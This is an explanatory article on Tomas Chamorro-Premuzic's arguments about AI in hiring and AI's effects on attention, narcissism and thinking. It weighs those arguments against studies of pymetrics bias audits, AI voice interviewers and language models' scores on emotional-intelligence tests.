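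Chamorro-Premuzic's case for AI in hiring begins with the claim that people are bad at choosing whom to hire. On Interactions' podcast *the ConversAItion*, he granted that well-designed structured interviews predict performance but said they are rare, and he compared most interviews to a first date. In *Building Ethical AI for Talent Management*, a shortened reprint of a 2019 article, Chamorro-Premuzic, Polli and Dattner (2020) argue that removing bias from AI is hard but "far easier than removing it from humans themselves".

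A trained model gives the same score to the same data, so an auditor can run it on a million applicants and see whom it rejects, which is impossible with a hiring manager. The article recommends such audits by outside experts, along with informed consent, compliance with existing hiring laws, and scoring that aims for both fairness and accuracy. It presents AI as a way to avoid the problem that intelligence tests predict performance but put some groups at a disadvantage.

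The article's author notes list ManpowerGroup as his employer and Frida Polli as chief executive of pymetrics, which sold algorithms of this kind. The study of pymetrics by Bommasani and colleagues is therefore an unusually direct test of the argument. It covers about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics supplied the data but could not edit or veto the research.

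US regulators treat a hiring method as suspect if it selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant. Overall, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, which passes, and the company's own researchers had reported the same. But the regulators' guidelines apply to each job separately. Among the 772 positions with enough data, 10.6% failed the test for Black applicants, after a correction for the number of tests. About a quarter of all applications from Black applicants went to positions that failed.

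Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. In a study it funded, outside researchers had inspected seven models and found that the company did constrain them during training. So Pymetrics had followed much of the article's advice, including an audit, but some of its models still put Black applicants at a disadvantage when real people applied.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that 4% of the applicants who tried for ten positions got a negative recommendation for every one, more than chance would produce. In simulations, an applicant would have to make 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large American firms, rejections looked independent. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced manager can try another firm, but that helps less if both firms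 use the same vendor.

None of this shows that human recruiters would have been fairer to the same applicants. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, and their results supported Chamorro-Premuzic's position. They advertised real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored the same 1,019 interviews. Shortlists based on the AI's scores had over 10 percentage points more women and over 7 points more people from underrepresented racial minorities than those based on the recruiters' scores.

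The AI's scores were also at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting how applicants were doing in the job market a year later. Unlike the AI, the recruiters scored applicants differently depending on the time of day and tended to let an applicant's first answer affect how they judged the rest.

The result is impressive, but people who get a job don't necessarily do it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, so some high scorers may have found work partly because another employer's copy of the software also scored them highly. Asking for a recorded interview, with no interviewer present, also cut the share of applicants who continued by about 53%, compared with 20% for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, so an employer could score women more fairly and still lose many of them before scoring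 them.

### When AI conducts the interview

In the largest experiment so far, Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company hiring customer-service staff in the Philippines. They randomly assigned applicants to be interviewed by a human recruiter, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever of the two they chose. The AI used the recruiters' interview guide and told applicants at the start that it was an AI. Afterwards everyone took a standardised test, and human recruiters decided whom to hire.

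The company received 70,884 applications. According to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, 67,056 were eligible for random assignment, and the main comparison uses the 53,660 that went straight to the AI or to a human. Of the applicants the AI interviewed, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by people, a relative increase of 12%, or about one extra offer per hundred applicants. Recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. The AI group also had 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after a month.

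AI interviews gave the company a larger number of suitable staff from the same pool of applicants, but some accounts make it sound as though the AI had found better workers. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* reports that, among people who started, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay. In the paper, the 6% refers to everyone who had accepted an offer, including those who never turned up. The number of people who started and the number who stayed a month rose by almost the same proportion, so people who started were about equally likely to stay whether or not AI had interviewed them. In the revised version, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the new hires were no less productive.

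Given a choice, 78% of applicants picked the AI interviewer, though those who did tended to have lower test scores. Reports of gender discrimination fell from 5.98% to 3.30%. But 5% of the AI's interviewees ended the call because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of calls had technical problems. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, recruiters also took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at PSG, which he disclosed.

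The experiment supports Chamorro-Premuzic's complaint about interviews more than it supports his hopes for digital traces. The AI covered more topics and was more consistent than the recruiters, which is the purpose of a structured interview. It did not infer anyone's character from their voice or choose whom to hire.

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) had AI do more of the judging in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*. At micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work, an AI interviewed applicants for junior technical jobs and rated their skills. In the first of two experiments, 1,108 people completed the interview, and the researchers randomly decided whether recruiters saw the AI's report. A hiring manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen it then interviewed the shortlisted candidates. Of those chosen with the report, 46% passed, compared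 with 29% of those chosen without it.

The gap of 17.5 points has a standard error of 8.5, so the true gain could be close to zero or above 30 points. The second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a gap of 20 points, but so few people reached the final interview that the margin of error includes zero. About three-quarters of the people invited to the AI interview never completed it. Neither experiment measured how well people worked once hired.

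The study closest to Chamorro-Premuzic's current work at Russell Reynolds Associates is about leadership assessment. Dolan (2026) reports in *Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* that Pieter Bronkhorst and Jurgen Becker collected written answers from 15,411 applicants for leadership jobs at 283 companies. Each applicant had responded to about 20 simulated business problems, and the answers totalled about 33 million words. An algorithm sorted the text into 38 themes, which psychologists named as competencies such as "strategic thinking". Experts then labelled examples so that the model could recognise each competency in new answers. Bronkhorst works for Evalex, a firm that sells assessments.

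The researchers tried the model on 1,168 new applicants, whom three experienced assessors also scored. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.63, sharing about 40% of their variance. This substantial agreement shows that the model can imitate assessors, but the assessors may be wrong about who will lead well. One check against a real-world outcome used 80 leaders at a manufacturing company. With so few leaders, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.2 either way, nearly as large as the predictive validity of a Conscientiousness questionnaire.

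## What does he say AI is doing to human behaviour?

In *I, Human* (2023), Chamorro-Premuzic argues that AI is making people more distracted, impatient, biased, self-absorbed and predictable. He considers this a more pressing danger than mass unemployment or hostile machines, because it is already happening. In myHRfuture's *How AI Can Unlock Human Potential and Make Work More Meaningful*, he said the book was about the present and left predictions to others.

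Chamorro-Premuzic is fairly relaxed about AI's effect on jobs. In *5 Ways to Develop Talent for an Unpredictable Future*, he dismisses "apocalyptic fearmongering" and says people are less likely to lose their jobs to AI than to someone who uses it, though they would be out of work either way. He also cites a survey in which 58% of employers expected AI to create more jobs than it destroys, but the survey came from ManpowerGroup, where he then worked, and it measured employers' expectations rather than actual changes in jobs.

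He mostly used "AI" to mean the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, streaming services and dating apps. He explained in McKinsey's *In the ‘age of AI,’ what does it mean to be smart?* that he wrote most of the book in 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. Much of his evidence is therefore about phones and social media, and it may not apply to chatbots. A reviewer for the IET, a British engineering institution, said the book isn't really about technology at all.

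### Attention and patience

Chamorro-Premuzic traces distraction to how platforms make money. They profit from the time people spend on them and from predicting what those people will do, so they train algorithms to find whatever brings each user back. Attention is limited, and the more companies compete for it, the less of it people have left for anything else.

His main evidence is research on switching between tasks. In a 2023 podcast interview for the World Economic Forum, he said that someone who stops writing to answer a message needs 15 to 25 minutes to regain the same level of concentration. He also discussed the book's estimate that digital distraction costs $650 billion a year, about 15 times the cost of sick leave. The interviewer added that, according to the book, knowledge workers produce 60% of GDP. If both figures refer to the United States, where GDP was about $25 trillion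 in 2022, distraction costs roughly 4% of what those workers produce.

He says productivity grew until about 2008 and then stalled because people wasted their saved time on social media. A 4% loss spread over ten years would slow growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year, so distraction could be part of the explanation. But the financial crisis began at about the same time, so comparing dates can't separate its effects from Facebook's.

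The research on switching also doesn't show that years of interruptions weaken people's ability to concentrate. When Thoman asked Chamorro-Premuzic in *How AI is Rewiring and Rotting our Brains* what spending so much time online does to the brain, he replied, "We don't know yet." He thought people who predict ruined brains had little evidence, and he compared those who see no risk to people who called smoking harmless in the tobacco industry's early days.

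In *AI is making people think faster, not smarter*, an excerpt from the book, Chamorro-Premuzic (2023) argues that the internet makes people impatient by rewarding quick reactions, so they get into the habit of trusting their first one. Experts can often rely on their intuition because it comes from thousands of hours of practice. Most people on Twitter are just as quick and confident without the practice, and the algorithm shows their opinions to people who are likely to agree.

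The evidence in the excerpt is uneven. His most relevant evidence is research suggesting that people who look things up instantly online learn less in the long run and forget where they found the information. He also cites an estimate that the top 10% of online rumours account for up to 36% of retweets. A few popular items get a large share of the audience in almost any medium, so this is poor evidence of impatience. He says television and video games tend to encourage symptoms like those of ADHD, but restless people may also choose to spend more time on screens.

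He illustrates the argument with two stories from his own travels, meant to show that people adapt to the pace around them. When he went home to Argentina after a year in London, his friends asked why he was in such a hurry, and fifteen years later London seemed slow to him after New York. But the visit to Argentina was probably around 2000, before Facebook existed, so living in a big city can evidently make someone impatient without AI.

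### Self-absorption

Chamorro-Premuzic explains digital narcissism as a feedback loop. If he posts about what his cat had for breakfast and gets 15 likes, he will post something equally trivial the next day. Colleagues would soon tire of someone who talked like this around the office, but online the same behaviour can make them an influencer. Likes raise people's confidence without making them more competent, and he sees the same gap between confidence and competence in how companies choose leaders.

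Chamorro-Premuzic makes a strong and a weak version of the claim that AI is changing human behaviour, sometimes in the same answer. He told the World Economic Forum that there was evidence AI platforms had made people "more narcissistic". He then said that people were already narcissistic and that the platforms had amplified this and made such behaviour normal.

The best evidence on long-term trends doesn't fit the strong version of this claim, that social media has made people much more narcissistic. In *A Farewell to the Narcissism Epidemic?* (2024), Sandra Oberleiter and two colleagues combined studies that had given the same narcissism questionnaire to a total of more than half a million people between 1982 and 2023. Average scores did not rise over that period. If social media had such a large effect, they should have risen after about 2010.

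The weak version could still be true. The questionnaire asks people how they see themselves, and someone can post far more selfies than she would have in 1995 without thinking any better of herself. To find out whether the platforms are responsible, researchers could randomly hide the likes from some users and compare how much each group boasts. A correlation between narcissism and heavy use wouldn't be enough to show this, since people who enjoy attention have more reason to post.

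Not everyone who accepts that narcissism has increased minds it. In The Irish Times' *Self-awareness a key differentiator in a world of advancing AI* (2023), a commentator named Magnier said Irish people used to be too good at hiding their talents, and a little narcissism might help them succeed.

### Bias and predictability

He says an algorithm that learns from people's clicks shows them more of what they already believe, and that hiring algorithms can copy bosses' racial prejudices. But he thinks AI could challenge people's biases if it had better data. In its review of *I, Human*, Publishers Weekly singled this out as a hopeful note in a book that otherwise describes little psychological benefit from AI.

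He told Thoman that Netflix and Spotify could easily change their algorithms to broaden people's horizons, but that users would leave for services that gave them what they wanted. He concluded that the bias is in the human brain, not the AI. This understates the companies' responsibility, because they decide what their algorithms optimize for and, by his own account, could choose differently if they were willing to lose customers.

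He argues that a company can predict a customer's choices better just by offering her fewer options, even if it learns nothing about her. If a service offers a viewer three films, a random guess about which one she will choose is right 33% of the time. With 100 films, it would be right 1% of the time. He thinks companies have a reason to limit options because they profit from accurate predictions, and he compares a predictable customer to a friend who is easy to buy presents for.

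The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the company's task has become easier. The viewer may be as unpredictable as ever when she chooses for herself. To show that people have changed, he would need evidence that their tastes have narrowed, and his interviews contain none. Recommendations can also widen people's tastes, for instance by introducing them to music no local shop would have stocked.

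### Handing over the thinking

He also warns in the book that people will lose their curiosity, since there seems little point in learning something now if they can look it up later. When McKinsey asked him whether AI had made people dumb, Chamorro-Premuzic replied that a person with a smartphone can do cleverer things than anyone could in the 1960s, but that people don't usually do anything clever with their phones. He had relied on the same contrast between people's best and usual behaviour in his thesis.

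Chatbots made this concern more urgent, because they can write emails and strategies in addition to finding facts. In *Will AI make thinking extinct?*, a July 2025 column for Fast Company, he argued that thinking takes energy and that people avoid it when they can. He wondered whether people who had AI to think for them would forget how to think.

Research gives some support to this worry. Fortune (2025) reported on a survey in which researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. Heavy reliance on the tools was associated with weaker critical thinking. But the workers judged their own thinking, and they may have relied on AI most for tasks that needed little thought. New Scientist described research in which people who relied too much on AI while learning had weaker brain connectivity and found the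 material harder to remember.

People who let AI do a task probably think less about it at the time. It is much less clear that they lose the ability to think, because showing this would take studies that followed the same people for years, and Time (2026) noted that there weren't any. The same article described a study by the AI company Anthropic, based on more than 80,000 responses, in which lawyers reported the most benefit to their decisions from AI. Nearly half of them had also found it unreliable at times, so the people who gain most from AI may also be the ones it misleads.

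Tay, another organizational psychologist, is more hopeful. *Training better humans with AI* (2025), which Tay wrote with two colleagues, argues that thoughtfully designed AI could help people become better. Their emphasis is on design, whereas Chamorro-Premuzic, according to People Matters, locates the danger in people's failure to regulate how they respond to the technology. His own account of platforms that make money from distraction supports Tay's emphasis, because it is hard to control your use of a product designed to be irresistible.

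### The IQ battle and the EQ battle

As a remedy, Chamorro-Premuzic suggests that people cultivate qualities machines lack. The first is curiosity, or "learnability", meaning a desire to understand things in depth. He says that since anyone can now get an answer, people who ask good questions have the advantage.

His advice about knowledge is inconsistent. He told McKinsey that there is "really no advantage in being knowledgeable", but he told Thoman that people need deep expertise in at least one or two areas to catch AI's mistakes. The second advice is better, because someone who knows nothing about tax law will not ask a good question about it or notice when the answer is wrong.

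The other half of the remedy is emotional. He told the World Economic Forum that "the IQ battle is probably lost against machines" but that the EQ battle offered people a chance to stand out. He said much the same to Quartz, and predicted that employers and customers would greatly value anyone with a human touch. He compared ChatGPT to fast food, which is cheap and popular but also made some people want fresh ingredients and good restaurants. He hopes that an abundance of machine-made text will likewise make people want to talk in person.

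He listed empathy among the qualities that AI "won't emulate or won't replicate". Two years later, Katja Schlegel, Nils Sommer and Marcello Mortillaro (2025) published a study in *Communications Psychology* that casts doubt on at least the claim that AI won't emulate it. They gave five standard tests of emotional intelligence to six language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tests describe situations, such as a colleague taking credit for someone's idea, and test-takers have to say what the person would feel or the best thing to do. The models answered 81% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56% for people who took the tests in earlier research.

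The researchers then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of the tests and gave both the old and new versions to a total of 467 people. The two sets were about equally difficult, so the model could write usable questions about emotions as well as answer them.

A high score on an emotional intelligence test doesn't mean that a model cares about anyone. These tests measure whether someone knows the best response, and a con artist could do well on them. Caring involves wanting things to go well for another person and being willing to give something up for it, as a friend does when she cancels her evening to sit in a hospital. The tests also cover only part of emotional intelligence. Choosing the calmest reply on paper is easier than giving it when angry, and a model may have no anger to control.

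The distinction may matter less for his career advice than he hopes, though. An employer who wants someone to calm angry customers is paying for the right words, and language models are good at producing those. People keep an advantage where customers or colleagues want to know that a person means what he says, as a patient might with a nurse. But in the Philippine hiring experiment, most applicants who had a choice preferred to talk to the AI.

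Chamorro-Premuzic partly anticipated this. He told the World Economic Forum that when people say AI isn't creative, funny or empathetic, he replies, "neither are most humans". The test results are more consistent with that joke than with his claim that AI won't emulate empathy.

Publishers Weekly called *I, Human* astute and praised its prose, but said Chamorro-Premuzic sometimes wandered away from AI, for instance to celebrate humility. Irish Tech News' reviewer thought he argued his points well but found the book a little depressing, and wondered if it was too late to act on his advice. The reviewer also suspected that scores on the end-of-chapter quizzes depend largely on whether the reader can remember life before the internet. This criticism is awkward for an expert on tests, since a quiz like that might measure readers' age as much as their habits.

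### His views in 2025 and 2026

He now writes about AI mostly as something that managers have to deal with. QOSHE, a site that collects newspaper and magazine columns, lists 50 that he wrote for *Fast Company* between April 2025 and March 2026. Ten have AI in the title and cover subjects such as AI literacy, failed company strategies and whether to use AI for performance reviews. He still writes about his older worries too. In January 2026, three days after a column on how AI could reduce bias at work, he published one on why people should worry about the decline of reading.

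That month he also appeared on the podcast of his new employer, Russell Reynolds Associates, in the episode *The Truth About Talent, AI, and Why Some Leaders Get It Wrong* (2026). The topics included "AI workslop" (AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves colleagues to fix its problems) and AI's effect on the career ladder. If AI takes over the routine work that junior staff learn from, companies will have to find another way to train their future leaders.

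He still contrasts IQ with EQ. In an interview with Martha Clemont Rochford for *Executive Talent Magazine*, he said that AI could do "the IQ part of things" and gave a recipe for predicting who will lead well: 40% people skills, 20% intelligence, 20% drive and 20 or 30% past experience. The higher figure brings the total to 110%, so the recipe is best taken as a rule of thumb. He also said that his industry underrates intelligence, so he evidently doesn't think leaders can leave all the thinking to AI.

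His involvement with generative AI has changed the most. In 2023 he told the World Economic Forum that it was overhyped and that its accuracy probably had a ceiling, although in the same interview he asked people who mocked its mistakes to imagine version 14 or 15. Language models have since become far more accurate. He told Rochford that Russell Reynolds Associates had formed a partnership with OpenAI, exclusive within its industry, to build what he calls a "synthetic brain" from the firm's data and its consultants' knowledge. He therefore has a commercial reason to speak well of the technology and to insist that clients still need expert advisers.

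He opposes letting AI appoint executives without human judgment. But he thinks automation makes sense for the high-volume recruitment he saw at ManpowerGroup, which might need 50,000 people in two weeks, because an employer can tolerate many individual mistakes, though they are harder on the applicants it wrongly turns down.

He has said little about regulation. He told Thoman that "research and regulation are needed" to protect people and consumers, but did not propose specific rules. In the same interview, he called headlines about AI ruling the world "probably an exaggeration". He compared such fears with earlier alarm about writing and newspapers in a talk described in People Matters' *Staying human in an AI age*. Beyond brief remarks like these, he has said little in public about whether people could lose control of AI or whether it could cause human extinction.
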